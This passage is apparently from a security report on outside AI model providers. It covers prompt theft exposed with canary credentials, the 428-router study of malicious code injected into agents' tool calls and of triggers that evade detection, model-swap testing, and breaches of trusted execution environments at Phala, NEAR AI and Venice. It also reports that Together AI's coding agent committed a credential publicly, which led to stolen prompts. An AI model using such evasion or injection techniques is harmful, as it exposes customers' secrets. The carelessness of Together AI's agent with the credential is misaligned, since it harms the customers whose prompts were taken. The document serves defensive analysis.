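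A private link is often all that protects a document, so a provider that stores the link has stored the most sensitive part of the prompt, though MiniMax might argue that its scanner fell under the safety exception. StreamLake told OpenRouter that MiniMax had content moderation running before 22 October and turned on ZDR afterwards. If this third-hand account is right, customers had been marking requests ZDR for months before MiniMax turned it on.

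Two of the resellers warned their customers. Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, so customers got the model they had asked for from a company they had not chosen. Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and advised users of three of its models to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed.

Dragos advises customers to choose their providers themselves, test whether privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. It thinks buying directly from the company that runs the model exposes customers less than any option except running a model in-house. It thinks most teams should run models in-house only for their most sensitive work, and the cheapest complete machine it lists for doing so costs $6,950.

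### How Together AI's coding agent exposed stored prompts

Together AI, an American provider that runs other developers' open-weight models, made a different mistake. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the company's disclosure of 21 November. The company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, with authorisation, and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. Most came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July.

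An AI coding agent working on one of Together's public GitHub projects committed a credential that gave access to the private repository. This saved the credential in the project's permanent history, where anyone could read it. Together's automatic scanner detected it and the company reverted the commit, but an intruder had already used the credential to download the samples.

The intruder then searched the samples for credentials and tested those they found. Five were Dragos's canaries. Together is still investigating whether any of the others were real and whether the samples contained sensitive personal data. It says it has no reason to believe the intruder passed the prompts on, and understands the copies no longer exist. Outsiders cannot check that, and a customer whose secret was in a sampled prompt should replace it regardless.

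The samples date from about the time of Dragos's earliest break-in, so Together may be one of the three unnamed providers, but the dates alone do not prove it.

As with the benchmark's OpenRouter key, an agent that could read Together's credential put it where others could find it, without anyone at Together having to paste it. Together has since moved towards short-lived credentials with narrow permissions and now checks every proposed code change for secrets. Limiting the credentials is the more dependable measure, because a scanner detects a secret only after it is in the code, and bots that search GitHub can find it before anyone responds to the alert.

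The intruder took stored copies, so ZDR would probably have helped here, unlike in the late-October theft. After the leak, Together made ZDR the default for new accounts, but existing customers have to turn it on themselves, which Together advised for those with sensitive prompts. OpenRouter also lists a disclosure from Phala, where an attacker read requests on a server that was meant to be specially protected.

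### Tests of 428 routers

Canaries work just as well for testing intermediaries. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues divided router attacks into four classes and measured how often they occur across 428 routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

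The researchers sent requests through the routers and checked the returned tool calls for malicious code. They also planted their own secrets in the traffic, including Amazon canary keys and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and watched for anyone using them.

| Behaviour | Routers | Share of the 428 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) | 2.1% |
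| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 | 0.5% |
| Used planted credentials | 18 | 4.2% |

Of the 18 routers in the last row, 17 led to use of the Amazon keys, and one led to the theft of cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet. The sum was small, but the theft is the least ambiguous case in the study because a safety scan or software error would not empty a wallet.

Besides the 50-request wait, methods of evading detection included attacking only agents that were working on Rust or Go projects without asking for approval. Because such triggers can hide attacks, the count of nine is a minimum. The count of credential thefts is also a minimum, for the same reasons as in the Dragos study.

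In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how an honest router might become dangerous. When they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, strangers used it to process about 100 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. They also set up poorly secured decoy routers, which received about two billion tokens of other people's work, including 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was acting without asking its user for approval, so it would have run an altered command immediately.

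Security Arsenal, a security firm, describes a similar case. Strangers found a decoy server, relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free model access. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its conversation history and lists of the developer's files and the actions the agent could take on the computer. The decoy's operator did not use this information. The developer had probably chosen a free model from a directory and had no reason to suspect that the name was false.

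The 2.1% is not an estimate for reputable providers, because Liu and colleagues sampled markets where sellers are often anonymous and prices low. Those markets are a sensible place to look for attacks, but their sellers are unlike the companies an insurer would sign a contract with. A named business with large customers has more to lose from one discovered theft than a seller who can open a new shop the next day. The result for paid routers, one in 28, is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 18%.

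The rate among established intermediaries may well be far lower, but this study did not measure it. A clean result would be strong evidence of a low rate only if the sample were large. If researchers tested 30 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### Whether the model served is the model sold

A provider or router can also cheat customers by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. Asking the model its name is not a reliable check, because models sometimes misidentify themselves and an operator can tell a model to claim any name. Customers therefore have to infer which model is running from its replies.

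Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can give different replies to the same question. The insurer therefore can't judge a provider by a single odd answer. It has to collect many replies from both a trusted copy and the provider under test, then test whether the two groups differ by more than chance would produce.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It needs a measure of similarity between two replies, such as the number of positions at which both have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are replies from the provider, and *k* measures similarity, then

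MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if the models are the same, because replies from different groups then resemble each other as much as replies from the same group. To find out how large a value chance alone can produce, the tester repeatedly mixes all the replies, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. The tester counts the models as different if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which gives a false alarm rate of about 5%.

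With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints ran altered models, the test would correctly flag about 77 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so more than a third of the flagged endpoints would be false alarms. Repeating the test on the flagged endpoints with new replies would remove most of these false alarms.

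In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Replies from 11 of them differed from those produced by Meta's published weights, while chance would explain only one or two differences. A difference does not prove fraud, because the provider may have stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, used different settings or made a software mistake. In each of these cases, the customer still gets something other than the published model.

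In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found stronger signs of deception among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often to people in places where the official service is unavailable. They identified 17 of these services in 187 academic papers and audited three. Scores on the same tests differed from the official service's by as much as 47 percentage points. Replies did not match the advertised model in 45.83% of fingerprint tests, which compare answers to set questions with each model's known response patterns.

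A gap of 47 points is too large to blame on settings or rounding. The fingerprint result is less certain, because fingerprinting makes errors and the audit covered only three services. The three services, like the 428 routers, come from the less reputable end of the market. The finding also casts doubt on some of the 187 papers, which may report results for models that were never tested.

Customers can choose among several kinds of test, and a determined cheat has an answer to most of them.

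| Test | What the customer compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Share of correct answers | Similar scores can hide a swap, and a provider can recognise public questions |
| Fingerprint | Replies to set questions and each model's known habits | It needs earlier samples from the models a cheat might use |
| Comparison of replies | Two groups of replies to the same prompts | It needs a trusted copy and many replies |
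| Word probabilities | The probability the model gives each possible next word | Many providers do not reveal these numbers |

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues tested such methods against providers that try to avoid detection. Tests that relied only on text did poorly when the provider used a less precise version of the right model or substituted another model in only some requests. Tests that used the model's probabilities were more informative when the provider supplied them.

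A provider that swaps the model only occasionally saves less money but is harder to catch. If it swaps the model in a share *s* of requests, the MMD shrinks to *s* times its full value, and the tester needs roughly 1/*s*² times as many replies. If it swaps the model in one request in ten, a test that needed ten replies per prompt now needs about 1,000. The provider could also run the right model only for requests that look like tests, so the insurer should use questions that resemble its daily work.

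A hidden change to the prompt can have a similar effect to a change of model. Dragos found one seller that quietly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. If those tokens contain instructions, the right model may answer differently than it would have if given only the insurer's question. The insurer may also be billed for them. Its short question about the hose might come to 300 tokens, so it could pay for more than four times the text it sent.

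### What a swap does to an assistant

A company tunes its assistant to the behavior of one model. It rewrites instructions until that model follows them, adjusts its software to the format of the replies, and sets its checks according to the errors it has measured. The instructions, software and checks may not work with a different model, even one that is just as good in general.

Tool calls are among the first things to fail. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published a test that compared tool calls from its own service with those from other providers running its Kimi K2 model. Some of the other providers returned many calls in an invalid format. Moonshot competes with these providers, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it also published the testing software. All the providers were supposed to be running the same weights, so even a provider's choice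 of software can disrupt an assistant. In the insurer's case, a strict format check would reject the faulty replies, and the customer would wait longer or get no answer.

Replies in the right format are more dangerous than malformed ones. In the earlier worked example, the outside model was wrong 10% of the time, and about 2.3% of the replies that passed the better checker were wrong. If a cheaper model with a 25% error rate replaces it and the checker performs as before, that share rises to about 6.6%. Rejections also rise, from 125 to about 238 per 1,000 replies. The insurer can count rejections every day without knowing which answers are right, so it can easily watch for a sudden increase as a warning sign.

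A swap can also weaken the checker. A dishonest intermediary might answer with the same model that the insurer uses for checking. The checker would then reject fewer replies, and the insurer might mistake the drop for an improvement.

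## Hardware attestation: proofs, a prototype and breaches

Attestation lets the insurer check which program will read its text before sending it, whereas canaries and tests of replies reveal misuse only afterwards. In June 2026 researchers published a formal argument that a router built around such checks cannot read its customers' requests. In November two providers that sell this kind of protection disclosed break-ins.

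### How a client checks the code before sending

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator can't read or change its contents. The insurer can't inspect a provider's machine, so its software requests an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running in the TEE.

When the machine loads a program into the TEE, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The insurer's software sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the TEE's certificate, which holds the public key for the encrypted connection.

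The insurer's software sends the customer's question only if the signature traces back to the maker of the hardware platform, debugging is off, and

*m* = *m*₀, *n* = *n*₀ and *h* = H(*c*)

Here *m*, *n* and *h* are the measurement, nonce and certificate hash in the statement. The software expects the measurement *m*₀, sent the nonce *n*₀ and has a connection open to a machine with the certificate *c*. If the software didn't check the measurement, the operator could load a different program. If it didn't check the nonce, the operator could replay a statement from before it changed the program. If it didn't compare certificates, the operator could present a genuine statement from one machine while the question went to another.

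To know which measurement to expect, the insurer needs the program's source code and a build recipe that always produces the same result. It can then read the code, build the program itself and store the measurement. The operator can also record each release in a public log that nobody can rewrite, which makes it hard to secretly give one customer a different version.

Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. A program that saved every prompt to a file would still get a valid attestation, and only someone who read its source code would notice.

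The measurement may also leave out something that affects how the program behaves. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits, a firm that sells security audits, reports that a malicious insider at Meta could have added a start-up setting that made the protected system load hostile code. The hardware did not measure that setting, so the attestation would still have been valid while the code copied every message to a secret server. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and rejects dangerous ones. The auditors recommend that a TEE treat anything it loads from outside the measurement as potentially hostile.

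### AEGIS, a router that cannot read its traffic

An ordinary intermediary reads everything because the insurer's encrypted connection ends on the intermediary's machine. In AEGIS, a prototype by Xie and colleagues, mostly at Beihang University, the connection ends in a TEE on that machine instead. A small program on the insurer's side checks the attestation and sends nothing if the check fails. If it succeeds, the TEE passes the question to the provider and returns the reply, both unchanged.

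The rest of the router stays outside the TEE, where the operator can still manage accounts and send bills. This outside part chooses a provider by name, but the measured program inside the TEE contains the providers' addresses, so the operator can't redirect a question to its own server.

| Part | Who runs it | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | Insurer | The question and the reply |
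| Relay in the TEE | Operator, who should not be able to look inside | The question and the reply |
| Rest of the router | Operator | The insurer's key to the router, the provider keys, the model's name, usage counts, the size and timing of messages |
| Outside model | Provider | The question and the reply |

AEGIS doesn't protect a provider key that the insurer has stored with the intermediary, because the prototype keeps those keys outside the TEE. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting them with a key that only the TEE holds, but have not built this.

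Xie and colleagues criticise other gateways that use TEEs for letting clients verify the code only after sending their prompts, when a failed check can no longer keep the text private. Those gateways also tend to do more work inside the TEE, so there is more code to audit. The trusted path in AEGIS is 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source equivalent has 10,434.

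The formal argument imagines a game. The operator picks two questions that look the same from outside, with equal lengths and timing. The client sends one of them at random, and the operator guesses which. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the operator's advantage is the distance from one half. Xie and colleagues prove that

|P(correct guess) − ½| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅

Each ε is the advantage an attacker could gain by defeating one component: the TEE's memory protection, its faithful execution of the program, the attestation signature, the encrypted connection to the client, or the one to the provider. If all five are negligible, so is the sum. The theorem also assumes that the relay leaks nothing through logs, error messages or other outputs. The researchers support this assumption with tests and code review and leave a machine-checked proof to future work.

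The condition that the two questions look the same from outside matters in practice because many models send their replies piece by piece, and someone who records the size of each encrypted piece can sometimes reconstruct the text. The router's operator is especially well placed to do this, because it handles every connection and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. AEGIS does not disguise the sizes. The insurer could reduce the leak by requesting each reply in one piece, although the reply's total length would still be visible.

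In the laboratory, all four router attacks that Liu and colleagues described worked against an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked all four because the operator had no readable text to alter or copy. The researchers' attempts to send the relay to an unknown provider or redirect it to an attacker's server also failed. These were yes-or-no tests of what the operator is able to do, not measurements of a detection rate that a cleverer attacker might lower.

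The protection adds little delay. For a short request, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without a TEE, so the protection itself adds about two. Opening a checked connection takes another 12 milliseconds, once per session. The delay grows to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, which would matter only if the insurer forwarded photos of the floor. Calls to real providers took about a second in total, and all 300 of the researchers' basic test requests succeeded.

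Xie and colleagues argue that a customer's own coding agent could audit such a short program. They tested this by planting ten faults, each breaking one of the relay's security rules. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing one that involved a mismatched destination and one that let the operator influence which model the request named. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version. Ten faults are too few to show that an agent would find nearly all of them, because even if they were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with missing about a quarter of faults in general. A malicious operator would also hide a fault more carefully than a researcher who wants to measure detection. The researchers treat the result as evidence that agents can review the code, but not that a review would be complete.

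One assumption that limits what AEGIS can do for the insurer is that the provider is honest, so AEGIS would have done nothing against the thefts inside providers that Dragos uncovered with its canaries.

The hardware must also be secure. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on the TEE technology in Intel's and AMD's server processors. An attacker who controls the server attaches a device to its memory and feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. The attack requires physical access, which rules out most thieves but not the company that owns the machine, the party a TEE is supposed to keep out. The AEGIS prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are not among the systems DDRop attacks.

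### Private inference and the breach at Phala

Some providers run the model itself inside a TEE, which is called private inference. The question stays encrypted until it reaches the protected machine, so the provider's staff should not be able to read it. Customers would then have much less need to assume the provider is honest, and they could check the code for zero data retention instead of relying on a promise.

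Phala, which sells private inference, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the canary tests, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Miller, who reviews such systems as a volunteer, writes that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which left the TEE's protection unused. The attacker also needed to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

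The developer Steve Phillips had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic went through software left in bypass mode. In May, Miller's public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, found that every Phala model it checked through the gateway RedPill started from a developer version of the operating system. That version let the operator log in to the protected machine. Phala could have switched to the production version without other changes. The two accounts do not establish a link between this setting and the November breach.

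In May, attestation worked as intended, since it let an outsider see that the wrong system was running. But it could protect only customers whose software refused to connect to that system. Phala's sales page, *Private Inference*, advertises a check "before sending one byte", in which the customer's software can compare the measurement with a list of approved releases. Phala also invites customers to keep their existing software and change only the web address. A customer who changes only the address gets a signed receipt with the reply, which can be useful evidence later but can't stop the prompt from going to the wrong machine.

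Many customers could not check the attestation. Most of Phala's traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, came through OpenRouter until it stopped after 11 November. An insurer that reaches a TEE through an ordinary intermediary reveals its question to the intermediary and has to rely on it to check the attestation.

An earlier break-in also shows how much security depends on the systems around the TEE. Phala rents out protected machines, and a flaw in its management software let an attacker change other customers' machines. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker added a malicious start-up script, which may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala's timeline puts the first confirmed change at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, before Phala's own monitoring had detected it, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour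 later. It told affected customers to replace their machines and every secret stored on them.

### Hostile code inside NEAR AI's protected environment

An attacker broke into software running inside an active TEE at NEAR AI, another private inference provider. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The attacker used the flaw to run code on one server and could have seen customers' requests there on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

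The attacker reached systems without such protection from that server. They downloaded account details of about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents running on an old system outside the TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored conversations from its Private Chat service. It revoked the keys, replaced its credentials, repaired the software on all its servers and contacted the users it had confirmed were affected.

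Miller's account puts more of the responsibility on NEAR AI. One of SGLang's administrative functions can run code contained in incoming data, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. An error in its own proxy, which should have blocked outside requests to that function, then let the attacker through. Miller says the attack happened between 6 and 8 November, so a cautious customer should treat confidential requests from all three days as exposed.

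A valid attestation would not have revealed the intruder. The hardware measures a program when it loads, and an attacker who later exploits a flaw in that program does not change the measurement. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside.

The public code gave outsiders a chance to find the problem. teemoon, a company that makes an app for using NEAR AI, had reviewed every release since July. It noted the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy blocked attackers. But it missed the function that could run code and the error in the proxy. In May, Miller's registry had given NEAR AI its better security rating, provided the customer used a strict checking program. That rating mostly reflected how well customers could identify the software, and the attacker exploited software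 that customers had correctly identified.

The same kind of strict check can catch dishonest or careless model swaps. According to the registry, on 5 May it caught a Qwen model about to answer a request for a DeepSeek model. The check compares the model's name with the one requested, which is much quicker than collecting many replies for a statistical test. However, it is only as reliable as the attested software that supplies the name.

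### A replaceable key at Venice

Venice resells private inference from NEAR AI and Phala. Its customers encrypt their questions for the TEE, so Venice should be able to pass them on without reading them. In November, the researcher KTibow reported that the replies were less safe, because the key that the TEE uses to encrypt a reply travels outside the encrypted question, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites.

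As Miller explains, an insider at Venice or someone who broke into its server could therefore substitute their own key and read the replies. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat everything written so far, so the reply would also contain the customer's questions. Neither account reports an actual theft. AEGIS avoids this weakness because each reply returns through the same encrypted connection that the client checked before sending.

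Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw. In the registry's May results, only one of 22 entries, a Venice model, passed every automated check required of it. Many of the others failed because a server was unavailable or did not supply all the evidence, so they were not necessarily less secure. The automated checks covered the key for the question, but a customer could easily have taken a pass to mean that the whole exchange was private.

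### Why the proof and the breaches disagree

These failures are consistent with the AEGIS theorem, which applies only to systems that meet its conditions. Each failure broke a condition of that kind.

| Case | What failed | Could checking the measurement have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phala, November | The TEE's protection was bypassed and an outside dashboard was open to attack | Only if the measurement included the bypass mode |
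| NEAR AI | The attested software had a flaw, and its settings left out a password | No, because the approved software was running |
| Venice | The reply key was not tied to the client | No, because the fault was in how the parties exchanged keys |
| WhatsApp audit | A start-up setting could load hostile code | No, because the hardware did not measure the setting |
| DDRop | The hardware's memory protection | No, because the check relies on that hardware |

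The theorem adds up the chances of breaking the hardware or the cryptography, which it assumes are negligible. It gives no probability that somebody forgot a password or left a server in the wrong mode. Suppose that a private inference service depends on five such conditions, and that each has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others. All five then hold with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

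so there is nearly a one-in-four chance that something is wrong, however strong the encryption is. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short list of conditions is worth having. AEGIS keeps its list short partly because it only relays text. A private inference service also has to run a model, which takes far more software, and all of it can read the prompt.

The checking software can be faulty too. As of May, a verification program from Phala, which the registry relied on, read signed statements from Nvidia and Intel without checking the signatures. An attacker who forged those statements could have passed that part of the check.

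Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which NEAR AI and Phala build on. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of pays outsiders to report flaws in the software. The breaches are therefore poor evidence of how safe a well-audited service could be. They also can't show that private inference is riskier than ordinary inference. Miller notes that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic and that one was apparently among the three providers OpenRouter removed, but three is too few to compare rates.

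For the insurer, private inference is still better than a promise alone, because fewer people can read a question and outsiders can look for mistakes, but it does not justify starting to send names and policy numbers.

### Private inference at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere

The largest vendors are at an early stage with private inference. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it, according to Miller, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on it. Until they offer it, an insurer that wants their most capable models has to rely on their data retention terms.

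Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, added private inference to its Model Vault service on 16 September at no extra charge. Model Vault gives each customer its own installation of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service runs Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia's AI chips in their protected modes. Earlier systems mostly protected only the main processor. DDRop attacks the Intel and AMD technologies, so a customer still depends on the physical security of the data centre.

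Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can read customers' data. Intel keeps a record of the approved configuration and can confirm that a machine matches it at startup. A match shows that Cohere's approved software is running, but customers also need to know what that software does. Cohere plans to publish the code so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak prompts.

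Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens only when the machine starts or for every request. Cohere says that every request returns an attestation report, but a report that arrives with the reply can't protect data already sent in the request. An insurer considering Model Vault should ask whether its own software can get a fresh attestation, check it before sending a request, and withhold the request if the check fails.

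## Tracing the sources of a combined answer: records and audits

Attestation can establish which program processed the insurer's question, but the reply is still ordinary text. Once the assistant has worked that text into its own answer, readers can't tell from the wording which parts came from the outside model. If the customer disputes the answer a year later, the insurer can trace its sources only through records it made at the time.

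### What disappears in a paraphrase

Suppose the outside model replies that the policy probably covers the floor, but that the exclusion for slow leaks could apply if the hose had been dripping beforehand. It cites the policy wording and an ombudsman's decision. The assistant then tells the customer that her policy covers the damage.

The assistant's sentence is easier to read and may well be correct, but it omits the vendor, the model version, the time of the reply and both documents. It also omits "probably" and the condition about dripping. The missing condition is the most urgent problem because the customer may know that the hose had dripped for weeks. The insurer would need the version and time if it later learned that a model was faulty and wanted to find every answer that relied on it.

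Each rewording makes a claim's origin harder to find. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes how Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page but gave no link. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader who followed the citations as far as the paywall would still not know who had made the claim.

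### Three separate questions

Someone who asks where an answer came from may want to know which model wrote a passage, which source supports it, or which parties saw the customer's data. In this case, the insurer's own model wrote the sentence about the floor after reading the outside model's reply, and the policy clause supports that sentence. The provider, any intermediary and perhaps a search engine received the facts about the hose and the empty house.

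Answering one of these questions accurately doesn't settle the others. A customer can see a correct citation of the clause without learning that another company read about her claim. Apple notifies users that a request is going to ChatGPT, so they know who will receive it but not whether the reply is well supported. Knowing a model's name also doesn't establish who ran it.

If the assistant calls an outside model and discards the reply, the customer reads none of that model's words, but the provider has still received her information. The same is true of calls to a checking model. The insurer therefore needs a record of every outside call, including those that contributed no text to the answer.

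### A minimal record

The insurer's software could store these fields for each call.

| Field | Entry in the insurer's case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Second sentence of the answer, paraphrased | Finding outside material in the answer |
| Companies | The provider and any intermediary | Telling the customer who received her facts |
| Model | The name requested and the name in the reply | Finding other answers from a faulty version |
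| Call | The provider's ID for the reply, date and time | Matching the provider's logs and the terms in force that day |
| Data sent | The clause, the cause of damage, the number of days empty | Establishing what left the company |
| Sources | The edition of the policy, the ombudsman's reference number, the date of retrieval | Checking whether they support the answer |
| Doubts | "Probably", and the condition about dripping | Restoring what the paraphrase left out |
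| Checks | Clause wording matched, ombudsman's decision found | Establishing what the insurer knew when it answered |
| Original reply | A restricted copy, or only its hash | Settling disputes about what the reply contained |

Ordinary software can fill in most of the record from the call itself. The passage field is harder because only the assistant's model could identify which outside sentence it was rewording, and even it may not be able to. The software can number the sentences in the outside reply and require the model to attach those numbers to what it writes. It can then reject numbers that match no sentence in the reply, but it can't easily detect a number that the model left out or attached to the wrong sentence. When in doubt, the insurer should follow the information-flow rule and treat the whole answer as influenced by the outside reply.

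Some claims rest on a calculation, such as the number of days the house stood empty. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a display that shows the steps and results behind such a claim when a user hovers over it. The insurer could show the two dates it subtracted.

In a longer chain, each agent has to pass on its records, or the insurer can trace an error only as far as the last agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies how to locate the agent responsible for a citation mistake.

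The record is also another store of customer data, so the insurer needs to restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it. Keeping only a hash of the reply reduces the amount of data exposed. The insurer could then confirm that a copy produced later is genuine, but could not recover a lost reply.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

Two existing formats cover much of this record. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes how things came to exist using entities (such as documents), activities that use and produce them, and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Here, the consultation is an activity that generated the outside reply, which is an entity. The combined answer is another entity, derived from the reply and the clause. PROV also distinguishes a quotation from a looser derivation. It has no standard term for doubt, so the insurer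 would have to add its own.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many companies already use it to find faults. Its *Gen AI* conventions define names for details of each call to a model, including the reply's unique ID, the name of the model that generated it and the amount of text processed. These conventions suit the company, model and call fields of the insurer's record, but an ordinary log of calls does not link a sentence in the answer to the page that supports it.

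OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the recorded provider name "may differ from the actual model provider". Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so logging software may record OpenAI as the provider when another company's model answered. The server's address and the model name in the reply can help identify the real system, but a dishonest intermediary can falsify the model name, and the address identifies only the first company in the chain.

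The insurer could use OpenTelemetry to record the calls and PROV to record the links between texts, with the reply's ID connecting the two records. OpenTelemetry's conventions may still change, since *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives their status as "Development". An entry can follow either format and still be wrong, for example when the outside model cites a decision that doesn't support its claim.

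### How often citations fail

For a study by the EBU and BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing sources and claims that the cited source did not support. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

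The study gives several examples of links that looked credible but did not exist. In one answer, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research without supporting the claims. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotes.

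Broadcasters have an interest in prominent credit for their work, and their prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have produced more sourcing errors than ordinary questions would. The models have also changed since then. Among answers the BBC rated, the share with any significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the first BBC study and this one, even though the first study used paid versions of some assistants.

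Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a more recent audit that covers some of the same questions, found that six models cited at least one web address in 84.7% to 98.3% of their answers to news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%, while GPT-5 cited them second most often but ranked fifth, at 85.0%. The insurer therefore shouldn't treat a citation as a sign that a reply is right.

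Other studies checked whether citations support the text. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents, which compile long reports from many web pages. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports a 2026 audit in which Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 individual claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two benchmarks, DRBench and DRACO.

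| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | News answers with significant sourcing problems | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims without sufficient support | About 11% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Citation accuracy of deep research agents | 40% to 80% |
| DRBench | Citations whose page supports the claim | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
| DRACO | Citation quality of the best system | 65% |

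These figures can't be averaged or read as a trend. An answer with ten claims has ten chances to contain an unsupported one, so a rate per answer will usually be higher than a rate per claim. The result also depends on the checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), an automatic checker set to catch 90% of easy mismatches between claims and sources caught only 37% of harder ones that people had labelled. If 20% of citations were bad and all were of the harder kind, an audit with that checker would flag about 7% of citations, not counting false alarms. A checker that reads only the beginning of a cited passage can instead make the failure rate look several times higher than it is.

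Most of these audits tested finished products, whereas the insurer calls a model through a programming interface. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit using mental health questions, shows that the two can differ greatly. The researchers sent 380 requests to each of three models. Perplexity's Sonar always searched the web, while OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in only 50.3% of requests. When gpt-5.4-mini did not search, it still wrote substantive answers, averaging over 1,300 characters, but cited nothing. In English, it cited 21 websites in total, compared with 641 for ChatGPT. Google's and Perplexity's models were much closer to the corresponding products, so the gap depends on the vendor. An insurer that needs sources should test the exact interface it uses and treat any reply produced without a search as unsourced.

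Citations also leave out most of what a search returned. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages in its search results, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. Many of the uncited pages may have had no influence on the answer, but any of them could contain a planted instruction. An insurer investigating a strange reply therefore needs the full list of results, which the vendor may not supply.

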